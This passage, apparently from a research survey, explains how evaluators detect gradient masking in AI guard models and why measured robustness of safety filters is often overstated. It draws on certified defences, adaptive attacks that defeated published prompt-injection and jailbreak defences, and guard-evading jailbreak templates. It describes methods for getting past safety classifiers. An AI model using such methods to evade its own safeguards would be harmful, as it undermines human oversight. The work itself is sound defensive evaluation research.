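Kumar and colleagues get a certificate for prompts without using random edits. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions with up to 20 tokens removed from the end, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer to the end of a harmful prompt, one of these versions is the original, so the method flags the altered prompt whenever the filter would flag the original. On a set of harmful prompts, certified accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier.

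A faster version of the defence checks a random sample of the shortened prompts and has no certificate. When it sampled 30% of them, it caught over 90% of prompts with up to 20 added tokens. But a 30% sample includes the original prompt only 30% of the time, so the other detections must have come from shortened prompts that still contained some added tokens. The attack targeted the filter alone, not the randomised defence. An attack designed to survive partial erasure might do much better, and an attacker could also resubmit the prompt until the sample missed the original.

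Each of these certificates covers only a specified kind of change. Erase-and-check in this form covers tokens added at the end. Covering tokens scattered anywhere in the prompt takes far more checks. With the small classifier, the time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasure to 28 seconds for six tokens. The masking certificate covers replaced words but not insertions, because insertions change the length of the text. Neither method covers a paraphrase or translation that alters most of the text, or helps when the filter misses the original text.

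A certified verdict can also be wrong. Changing one word can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one, and a classifier certified to give the same verdict after any one-word change would misclassify one of the two texts. *Position* (2025) argues in its full title that certified robustness does "not (yet) imply model security".

No published certificate seems to cover a current guard model's verdicts on chatbot responses. The erase-and-check guarantee applies only when the harmful prompt survives intact inside a longer one. A chatbot asked to disguise its answer can reword all of it, which leaves no original text for the filter to recover.

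## Tests that reveal gradient masking

A failed gradient attack on a guard model looks the same whether saturation, rounding, noise or real robustness stopped it. Evaluators therefore need other tests to tell whether the gradient was useful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five patterns in attack results that suggest masking, and many later papers use them as a checklist.

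Gomes ran several of the attacks used in these checks on classifiers of small photographs. The table shows accuracy for one classifier with usable gradients and four that Gomes suspects of gradient masking. The numbers 8 and 16 are the largest changes allowed to a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. SPSA is a gradient-free attack.

| Classifier | No attack | One-step, 8 | PGD, 8 | SPSA, 8 | AutoAttack, 8 | One-step, 16 | PGD, 16 | PGD, no limit |
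|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 17.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on large one-step examples | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 88.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained with clipped updates | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
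| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% |

### One-step attacks beat iterative attacks

An iterative attack can take the same step as a one-step attack and then keep going, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Suppose the loss rises slightly over the first 0.01 of change to the input, dips, and then climbs steeply until the verdict flips at 0.05. A single step of 0.05 skips the dip and flips the verdict, while an attack with steps of 0.005 gets stuck at the small peak before the dip.

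None of the four suspect classifiers shows this sign, because PGD did better than the one-step attack on all of them. Training on large one-step examples produced a gradient that misdirected a single step but not PGD. Gomes therefore proposes another sign, which is the iterative attack doing far better than the one-step attack. But an undefended classifier can show such a gap too, so the gap needs to be compared with a robust model's.

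A bug in an iterative attack can make it do worse than a one-step attack even when the classifier's gradients are not masked. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found such a bug in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries: the code returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had fooled the classifier.

On text, a one-step attack would estimate the effect of every token swap once and make the ten best swaps together. An iterative attack would make one swap, recompute the gradient and repeat. Choosing the best swap in each round doesn't necessarily produce the best set of ten, so the iterative attack can do worse by chance. A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is therefore weaker evidence of gradient masking for text than for images.

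### Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks

A white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run any black-box attack, so white-box access should never make an attacker less successful. If an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them, the gradients are probably misleading.

Croce and Hein found a clear sign of gradient masking in a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Their best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores, reduced it to 20.44%.

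However, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, can beat gradient attacks even when they overstate robustness only slightly. One digit classifier has a mathematical proof that at least 93.32% of its verdicts are correct and can't be changed by perturbations within the allowed size. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, and the best gradient attack reduced it to 94.88%. Since no allowed attack could push accuracy below 93.32%, the gradient attack overstated robustness by at most 1.6 points. An evaluator should therefore consider the size of the gap as well as its direction.

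The sign can also be absent when masking is severe. On the classifier trained with clipped updates, SPSA only reduced accuracy to 41.0%, while PGD reduced it to 11.5% and AutoAttack to zero. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles, for example when the models in them mask their gradients.

For text, the black-box and gradient attacks have to work under the same rules. If the black-box attack may rewrite whole sentences while the gradient attack may swap only ten words, the black-box attack may do better just because it has more freedom. Equal results can mean that both searches are weak, as the tests on GPT-2 showed.

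### Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success

An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into an image of something else or make every pixel the same grey. A successful change therefore always exists, and an attack that can't find one isn't working. This check exposed the ballot classifiers described earlier, and it shows a problem with Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 4% accuracy under this test.

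The check missed the other three suspect classifiers in the table, which fell to 0%. It also missed the masking in Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the randomised image defence. An unlimited attack on that defence could turn a blank image into something with cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients worked. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found severe masking within the small changes that the defence was meant to resist. Gradients can therefore be useful for making large changes to an input even when they are unreliable for small ones.

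A model can also fail this check because the attack is faulty. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on six published robust image models, and each attack failed on at least two of ten images. They concluded that the evaluations of all six were unreliable. But Gomes also tested three of these defences, and unlimited PGD reduced their accuracy to 0%, so at least some of the failures probably came from the particular attack.

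An attack on an output classifier succeeds trivially if it can change the text without limit. An attacker could replace instructions for a weapon with a cake recipe, which the classifier would correctly label safe, so success in this version of the test shows nothing about evasion. The test can still be used to check the software, because an attack that can't get a "safe" verdict even when it can change every word must be broken.

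To test evasion, the evaluator has to hold the meaning fixed. He can allow any number of edits but count a success only if the edited response still violates the policy in the same way. Before the attack, he could list what makes each response harmful. Afterwards, a person or a separate model that hasn't seen the guard's verdict would check whether the edited text still contains the harmful content he listed. If the attack used a judge model during its search, the final count needs a different judge, since the search will have favoured texts that the first judge got wrong.

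But if the attack must keep the meaning fixed, a success rate below 100% is no longer a sign of masking, because a robust guard might recognise the harmful content however the attacker words it.

### Random sampling finds what gradients miss

Athalye and colleagues suggest testing the classifier on 100,000 or more random points within the permitted changes. A gradient attack is supposed to find rare errors efficiently, so if random sampling finds errors that the attack missed, the gradient was of little use. In the extreme case of the staircase classifier described earlier, PGD never moved, even though the classifier gave the wrong verdict on a fifth of all permitted points.

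Random sampling detects masking only when errors are common. On a randomised guard, it can also cause a false alarm because a few samples will get through by chance. The evaluator should therefore score each apparent success again.

For text, each random sample would be a version of the response with random permitted edits, such as up to ten words replaced with synonyms from a list. At Llama Guard's 0.71 seconds per verdict, testing 100,000 samples for one response would take about 20 hours on one machine, and 1,000 samples would take 12 minutes. Most evaluators will have to use 1,000 samples, which can only reveal errors that affect at least roughly one in every few hundred edited versions.

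### A larger allowance doesn't increase success

A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, and more, so the attacker's success rate should rise with the limit. Doubling the limit cut accuracy under PGD from 29.5% to 8.0% for the classifier trained on PGD examples, but only from 73.5% to 70.0% for Adversarial Interpolation.

One-step attacks even made images easier to classify for the classifier trained on large one-step examples. It was right on 71.0% of unaltered images, 77.0% after a one-step attack and 88.5% after a one-step attack with twice the allowance.

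In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) used a longer checklist that also requires attack success to rise with the number of steps. They trained digit classifiers with differential privacy, which clips the training updates and adds noise to them so that the model reveals less about individual examples. With some combinations of heavy noise and a high clipping limit, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar plateau as robustness. A guard trained with differential privacy on users' conversations might show the same effect, though this is an inference from small image networks.

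The check missed the masking in Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks, where larger changes did make the attack more successful. For text, the allowance could be the number of words swapped. Success might then level off even without masking, because only so many words in a response can be replaced without changing its meaning. The evaluator should record how many swaps were available.

### A noise defence that passed the checklist

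Athalye and colleagues said that these five signs might not cover every case, but others began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence didn't rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list this way and presents a counterexample.

Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks on photographs, with and without the noise, then attacked them with ordinary PGD and with EOT, which averages out the noise.

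| Network and permitted change | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2 out of 255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4 out of 255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2 out of 255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add between 2.5 and 10 points of robustness. With EOT, the noisy networks did worse than the networks without noise, so the apparent gain came from masking. (Popovic and colleagues took the checklist result from the defence's own paper and didn't repeat the five checks. Strictly, their experiment shows that the checklist failed as the developers had applied it.)

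A likely reason for the failure is that the masking was mild. On the first network, it inflated accuracy by about 8 points. Even without masking, black-box attacks usually leave accuracy about that much higher than gradient attacks do. For example, on a standard adversarially trained classifier, Croce and Hein's best gradient attack left 44.28% accuracy and Square Attack left 53.10%. Masking would have to raise accuracy under the gradient attack by almost nine points before Square Attack became the stronger of the two.

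The five signs can therefore show that a classifier masks its gradients, but their absence can't rule it out. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but accept that even this may miss some cases.

### Loss-surface plots

An evaluator can also inspect the loss directly, most simply by plotting it at increasing distances from an input along the gradient. Gomes found three typical shapes. The loss rises quickly and stays high for an undefended classifier, and rises much less for a robust one. For a classifier with masked gradients, it rises sharply close to the input and then falls again, so the gradient points up a narrow ridge.

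A two-dimensional plot adds another direction. This was how *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* revealed the spikes described earlier.

A curve with 50 points needs 50 verdicts, which take Llama Guard about 35 seconds. A 50-by-50 grid takes about half an hour. The plots can't prove that gradients are useful, because a guard's input has many thousands of dimensions and each plot shows only one or two.

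For text, an evaluator could take a version of a response that is known to evade the guard and differs from the original by ten words, then plot the guard's logit gap as he swaps in those words one at a time. If the gap stays flat for nine swaps and collapses at the tenth, a search that needs progress at every step would not have found this version by that path. He could also plot the loss as he moves the response's token vectors, but most points on that plot wouldn't correspond to any text.

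### Planted adversarial examples

All of the tests so far look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the attack on a problem with a known solution. The brute-force tests on GPT-2 followed the same principle, but this method uses the defended classifier itself:

1. Take one input and generate random variations of it, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly on it.
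2. Run all of them through the classifier and record the numbers that enter its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the inner variations, and another label to the variations on the limit.
4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every variation at the limit is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none has certainly failed. Zimmermann and colleagues repeat this test for many inputs and require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. They also run a random search with about as many queries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the test was too easy.

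The test flagged the evaluations of 11 out of 13 published image defences, all 13 of which later turned out to be much weaker than claimed. In one case, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. Its code had left part of the network in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Fixing this and running more steps let the attack find every planted example and reduced the real defence's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to at most 1%.

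Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but its developers had given it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test couldn't expose this because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. In the other, random search already succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks scored below 95% even though they had broken the real defence. The score measures only how often an attack finds the planted solutions.

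The test also showed that the original evaluation of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence was weak. The attack used in that evaluation found planted examples for only 60% of inputs. The unlimited attack had not revealed this weakness.

The method suits guard models well. The evaluator would keep the guard's network, replace only the part that turns its final internal vector into two verdict logits, and use texts with permitted word swaps as the variations. If the vector has 4,096 entries, a linear layer can almost always separate up to 4,097 texts, however the evaluator labels them. Because the labels are arbitrary, nobody has to check whether a planted text is still harmful, which avoids the main difficulty with unlimited changes.

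The range of the new layer's logits matters especially for guards. If the new layer produces moderate logits where the real guard produces extreme ones, the attack would do well on the test but fail on the guard because of saturation. Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original's.

With 1,000 variations, preparing one response would take about 12 minutes at Llama Guard's speed. The attack then has to run again on the modified guard, so the whole test takes a little longer than a second evaluation.

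Some systems block a response if either of two classifiers flags it. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a version of the test for a similar case, a classifier with a separate detector for adversarial examples. The attack must first find planted examples that the detector misses and then, in an inverted test, planted examples that it catches. An attack that ignores the detector will do badly on at least one of these tests. One published attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99%, and cut the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

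### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in the attack's own records. They define six indicators and match each one with a repair.

| Indicator | What the evaluator checks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | A smooth stand-in, or a loss computed from the logits |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many draws |
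| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The result fools a stand-in model but not the real classifier | A stand-in that includes the whole defence |
| Failure without limits | The attack fails even with unlimited changes | A different loss |

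These checks need little extra computation. Those in the third, fourth and fifth rows use only the records of an attack the evaluator has already run. Pintor and colleagues computed the other checks on ten inputs. The test for an unstable loss uses 100 random points per input, so it needs about 1,000 extra verdicts.

The indicators correctly identified faults in seven evaluations of image defences. Fixing these faults reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%, another's from 77% to 1% and a third's from 67% to 9%. No indicator appeared for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, both of which Pintor and colleagues had attacked properly. They warn that, as with the five signs, a stronger attack may still exist when no indicator appears.

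They also tried the method on a malware detector that reads a program's bytes. Bytes are discrete, like tokens, so they had to make the tiny random changes to the network's vectors and convert the results back to bytes. An evaluator could do the same with a guard but would have to choose the size of the changes carefully. If the changes are too small, every vector converts back to the original token and the loss looks perfectly stable.

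### Parameter-free attack ensembles

An evaluator can make an attack fail by choosing a bad step size or loss. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, removes these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD with different losses. Both start with large steps. Whenever progress stalls, they halve the step size and continue from the best point found so far. The third looks for the smallest change that changes the classifier's verdict, and the fourth is Square Attack. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

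Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic image models. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Running several attacks mattered because, on at least one model, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest such gap for Square Attack was 70 points.

AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 gradient steps and a further 5,000 queries per image. For a guard as fast as Llama Guard, the queries alone would take about an hour per response. AutoAttack's fixed settings also can't suit every defence. As described earlier, it greatly overestimated the robustness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

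AutoAttack changes pixel values, so it can't edit text, and its settings assume more than two classes. An evaluator could build a counterpart for guards from a gradient-guided token swap, a random search, a language model that rewrites the response, and a transfer attack from another guard. All four would have to preserve the response's meaning. An evasion would count if any of them got the response past the guard.

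### A worked diagnosis

The results in this example are invented. An evaluator starts with 100 harmful responses that a guard blocks, and may swap up to five or ten words in each. A separate script scores every final text on the real guard, and a judge confirms that the text is still harmful.

| Attack (invented results) | Evasions with 5 swaps | Evasions with 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, all swaps in one round | 8 | 12 |
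| Gradient, one swap per round | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 random variants | 15 | 23 |
| Random search on the logit gap | 31 | 44 |
| Gradient, one swap per round, margin loss | 47 | 66 |

Suppose the evaluator has run only the first four attacks. The results show signs of gradient masking. The iterative gradient attack gets 5 responses through, so the guard appears 95% robust, but the one-round attack gets 12 through, random variants 23 and random search 44. Doubling the number of swaps helps every attack except the iterative one. The gap between 5 and 12 could be chance, but the gap between 5 and 44 is much too large for that.

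One test for gradient masking is to run the attack without limits. Even when the iterative attack can change every word and ignore the meaning, it reaches a "safe" verdict on only 12 of the 100 responses. The search must be failing, because the attack could have turned any response into a cake recipe.

In the attack's records, the gradient is exactly zero on 88 responses, the same 88 that survived the unlimited attack. This guard converts its logit gap directly into a probability in 32-bit arithmetic. On all 88 responses the gap is above 16.6, so the probability rounds to 1 and the loss to 0. The iterative attack keeps a swap only if the loss rises, so it keeps none. The one-round attack makes ten arbitrary swaps whether or not the loss rises, and a few of them happen to work.

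If the gradients had been nonzero, the evaluator would have suspected a weak search instead and could have compared the estimated and true effects of a sample of swaps.

**Testing the explanation.** If saturation is the cause, a loss that uses the logits directly should fix the attack. He switches to the margin loss and reports the results in the last row of the table. The same search now gets 66 responses past the classifier, and all 100 without limits. It also beats random search and improves with more swaps, so the totals no longer show any of the signs of gradient masking.

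The evaluator then checks the repaired attack by comparing the attacks response by response. At least one attack got through on 71 responses, so the guard's adversarial accuracy under these rules is at most 29%. The repaired attack missed five of those 71. In a test with planted solutions, it found 91 out of 100, far more than the 14 found by random search but short of the 95% mark, so a better search would probably lower the guard's accuracy further.

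## What masking does to measured robustness

If an evaluator counts an attack's successes correctly, the attack success rate is a lower bound on the classifier's worst-case failure rate. Gradient masking makes the attack miss more errors, so the measured rate falls further below the worst-case rate.

### A lower bound with an unknown gap

Take 100 harmful responses that a guard blocks. Let W be the number for which some permitted edit would get the response through while leaving it harmful, and F the number for which an attack finds such an edit. Then

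F = W − O

where O is the number that the attack misses. (This is Uesato and colleagues' obscurity, written as a count.) After the attack, the evaluator knows F but not W or O.

Masking raises O by an amount that varies too much to correct with a standard allowance. In experiments described earlier, masking inflated accuracy under attack by about 8 points for a network with learned noise and about 78 points for a binary image network.

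Testing more responses doesn't close the gap between measured and actual robustness. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that common sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The same calculation for zero successes in 150 gives 0% to 2.4%. But these intervals only cover how the same attack would do on other prompts of the same kind. If masking has stopped the attack, testing 15,000 prompts would narrow the interval but still understate how often an attack unaffected by masking would succeed.

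An evaluator can raise the bound by combining the results of several attacks, or of the same attack at several limits. Mahmood and colleagues found that the results of one gradient attack on a ballot classifier didn't consistently rise or fall as they allowed larger changes to the input. The evaluator can then count every input broken at a smaller limit as broken at the larger one too.

Rerunning an attack with random noise in place of the gradient shows whether the gradient helped. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classifying it. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a large permitted change, every model failed except Hyperprior. Hyperprior's accuracy was comparable when the attack used random noise, so its real gradient had been about as useful as noise. *Keep It Real* also argues that any accuracy gained at smaller limits on the change is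 genuine, because masking doesn't depend on the limit. This is doubtful, because the gradients of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the randomised defence described earlier, worked for large changes but misled attacks limited to small ones.

### Reversed rankings

Masking hides more errors in some guards than in others, so a comparison can make the less robust guard look more robust. In this invented example, each guard starts with 100 harmful responses that it blocks.

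| Guard (invented) | Evasions found by a gradient attack (F) | Evasions that exist (W) | Missed (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| A with its logits multiplied by 20 | 6 | 46 | 40 |

Guard B is more robust than guard A, and the attack's results reflect this. Then A's developer multiplies its logits by 20. No verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5, but many probabilities now round to 1, and the attack finds 6 evasions instead of 40. The developer can report an 85% drop in attack success and a better score than B's, although A is as easy to fool as before.

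The measured difference in evasions between two guards is the true difference minus the difference in how many evasions the attack misses. The rescaled A truly has 16 more evasions than B, but the attack misses 35 more on A than on B, so A looks better by 19. The ranking reverses whenever the number of extra evasions the attack misses on the less robust guard exceeds the true difference.

Thermometer encoding is an example from the ICLR 2018 case study. Adding it to adversarial training seemed to make a model far more robust, but under better attacks the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

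Developers can also select for masking without meaning to. A team that trains twenty versions of a guard and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate will favour both robust versions and versions whose gradients happen to be useless to an attacker. If the second kind is easier to produce, the team will usually end up with one of those.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Evaluations of language-model defences have recently proved far too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; published at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, success rates were above 90% for most of them.

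| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% and 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
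| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

The benchmarks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Data Sentinel's figure is how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't exploited flaws in the scoring.

The four filters are the closest to this topic, but they screened inputs for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. Three are small BERT-based classifiers, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. The filter figures don't transfer directly to output classifiers, because attackers write prompt injections themselves but not chatbot responses.

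The attack that Nasr and colleagues used on the filters doesn't measure gradient masking, because it used no gradients. A language model proposed new texts after seeing the filter's confidence score and verdict on earlier ones. This search would have worked equally well whether or not the filters' gradients were useful. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a reinforcement learning attack. Such similar results give no sign of masking, but RPO is an instruction to a chatbot, not a classifier.

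The low original figures have more ordinary explanations. Many evaluations replayed fixed lists of known attacks, and others ran general-purpose attacks with little compute and without adapting them to the defence. Some of the successful injections also looked so much like routine office notes that a filter could have caught them only by flagging many harmless notes too.

Faults in the attack software can have the same effect. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a whitespace token cut a gradient-guided attack's success against one chatbot by 28%. Against another, success ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable set-ups that all included a system prompt. Success was 71% against an 8-bit version of that chatbot and 77% against the 16-bit version with the same settings. A reader could easily mistake this six-point difference for masking or for a gain in robustness from quantisation.

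To measure how much of a filter's measured robustness is due to masking, an evaluator would have to run several attacks on it under the same rules. Suppose fixed prompts succeed 2 times in 100, a standard gradient attack 10 times, the same attack with a loss computed from the logits 60 times, and a score-based search 90 times. The rise from 2 to 10 comes from searching at all, the rise from 10 to 60 comes from repairing the gradient, and the rise from 60 to 90 comes from a better search. Only the second rise measures masking. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for a current guard model.

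### Miscounted successes

The lower bound holds only if the successes are real, which means that each text that passes the guard is still harmful. The evaluator can read the guard's verdict directly, but he usually leaves the question of harm to a judge, another language model that labels texts as harmful or harmless. If the judge counts E harmless texts as harmful, the reported number becomes

reported successes = W − O + E

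Masking and judge error push this number in opposite directions. With 40 evasions in existence, 15 missed and 15 miscounted, the evaluator reports 40 and is right by accident. With 30 miscounted, he reports 55, and the figure is no longer a lower bound on anything. (A judge can also miss real successes, which works like a larger O.)

Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on 5,269,564 chatbot responses. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular chatbots. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured success rate as much as many claimed improvements in robustness do, though the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

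Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and an attack submits a text to it after each of 250 steps. If the judge's errors are independent, the attack would appear to succeed on about 92% of requests even if it never produced anything harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people. Its team took 100 harmful requests, ran five attacks on four open-weight chatbots, and used a judge called StrongREJECT to pick out the responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these. They found 1,437 harmful, or 22%, and 5,205 harmless. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

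The team then tested four other judges, including the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Aegis Guard, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on 45% of one chatbot's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's. Neither changing the threshold nor averaging the judges' scores helped much.

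Judges may do better on ordinary material than these results suggest. One judge had already flagged every response in the set, rightly or wrongly, so the set contained few plain refusals, which are easy to label. People also didn't label the responses that StrongREJECT had called harmless, so the study can't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. But an attack that searches for texts a judge will flag produces this same kind of difficult material, and evaluators rely on the judge to label it.

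Judge errors can also reverse the ranking of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that samples many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, from the highest success rate to the lowest. To illustrate with invented numbers, an attack with a 90% success rate and 20% precision would fall to 18%, below an attack with a 60% rate and 50% precision, which would fall to 30%.

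This correction is rough because it assumes one flagged response per request. If an attack gets ten flagged responses to the same request and each has an independent 20% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

Evaluations of output classifiers can also overstate robustness when the evaluator's judge is the same model as the defence's filter, as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Every response that passes the filter then counts as harmless, so measured attack success is zero however bad the filter is. A judge that merely resembles the filter will share some of its blind spots and miss the attacks that exploit them, even if the evaluator corrects for gradient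 masking.

It is practical to check some examples by hand. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 for each new attack or defence. If reviewers confirm 80 of 100 counted successes, the judge's precision on that material is probably between 71% and 87%, a range narrow enough to expose a badly inflated figure.

### Fixed prompt sets

A test that runs a fixed set of prompts doesn't use gradients, so masking can't distort its results, but the test also doesn't search for the worst case.

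Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and a general chatbot, which they counted twice because they ran it with two different moderation prompts, for a total of 15 models. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, in plain and altered forms. The guards judged only prompts, not chatbot responses.

Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard at the time, missed 1 of the 100 unsafe prompts in plain form. When the team placed the prompts inside 84 publicly known jailbreak templates, it missed 10% on average. But for every prompt, at least one template got past the guard. Its failure rate was therefore 10% against an attacker who picks a template at random and 100% against one who can try them all. Nine of the 15 models had a 100% failure rate against an attacker who can try every template.

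Four guards from IBM's Granite Guardian series did much better, missing at most 2% of unsafe prompts placed in one well-known story-telling template. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the template while keeping its logic. When each prompt was placed in the variant that worked best against them, the four guards missed between 29% and 98% of the unsafe prompts. Three of them had also flagged at least 92% of safe prompts placed in every version of the original template. They had apparently learned to recognise the template rather than the request inside it.

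The same study includes a search that uses gradients to choose tokens to add to the prompt. A single added token got past the guards 44.5% of the time on average, and slightly longer additions got past every guard at least 81% of the time. This is evidence against severe masking in these guards, at least when they classify prompts. How much the gradient contributed is unknown, because the team didn't run the same search without it. Measured robustness also depends heavily on how many tokens the attack can add. The guard with the lowest failure rate for one added token, 8%, failed 93% of the time with the longer additions.

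Bassani and Sanchez write that their unsafe prompts have only "negative predictive power", meaning that failing on them shows a guard has a weakness, but passing doesn't rule out failures on other prompts.

Young's evaluation of ten guards shows how misleading a fixed set of test prompts can be. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first on public prompts among the nine guards for which Young reports both scores, but only fifth on newly written prompts. The two sets aren't fully comparable, since the public one includes about 500 harmless prompts and almost all of the new ones are harmful. That difference explains only part of Qwen3Guard's drop to 33.8% on the new prompts, because it caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall. The new set has 145 prompts and a margin of error of about 8 points, so the order of the top few guards on it is uncertain.

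Llama Guard 3 8B caught 99% of the harmful prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's plain set and 21.8% of those in Young's set, which included many jailbreak prompts. These detection rates depend on the test prompts as well as the guard.

### Attackers without gradients

Outsiders can't use the gradients of a guard with private weights, so one could argue with some justification that masking does no harm in practice, or even helps by making attacks harder. Raina and colleagues found that saturated scores also weakened score-only attacks on text classifiers, so masking can slow down an outsider who sees the guard's probabilities.

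But outsiders have other methods, such as transfer. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, 2025) reports that attackers can improve their success against a guardrail they can only query by first using an offline model with known weights to rank the words by importance. This doesn't require a gradient from the masked guard. Huang and colleagues also list transfer and black-box optimisation as ways around masking, but they give no measurements.

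Search is another. The attack that got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time needed only their scores and verdicts. Search algorithms have also defeated GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a current guard model.

People may be even harder to stop than automated attacks, and gradient masking doesn't hinder someone who rewrites a text by intuition, because they don't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see an agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether it had a defence. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Rando and colleagues also conclude that manual attacks on language models still outperform automated ones at finding the worst inputs.

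Masking hurts the developer's own evaluators most, because they have the weights and could otherwise use gradients, their most efficient tool, to find errors before outsiders do. Outsiders keep nearly all of their tools. A developer who wants to deny attackers a useful score can withhold it instead, which gives the same protection against score-based search and leaves the internal tests intact.

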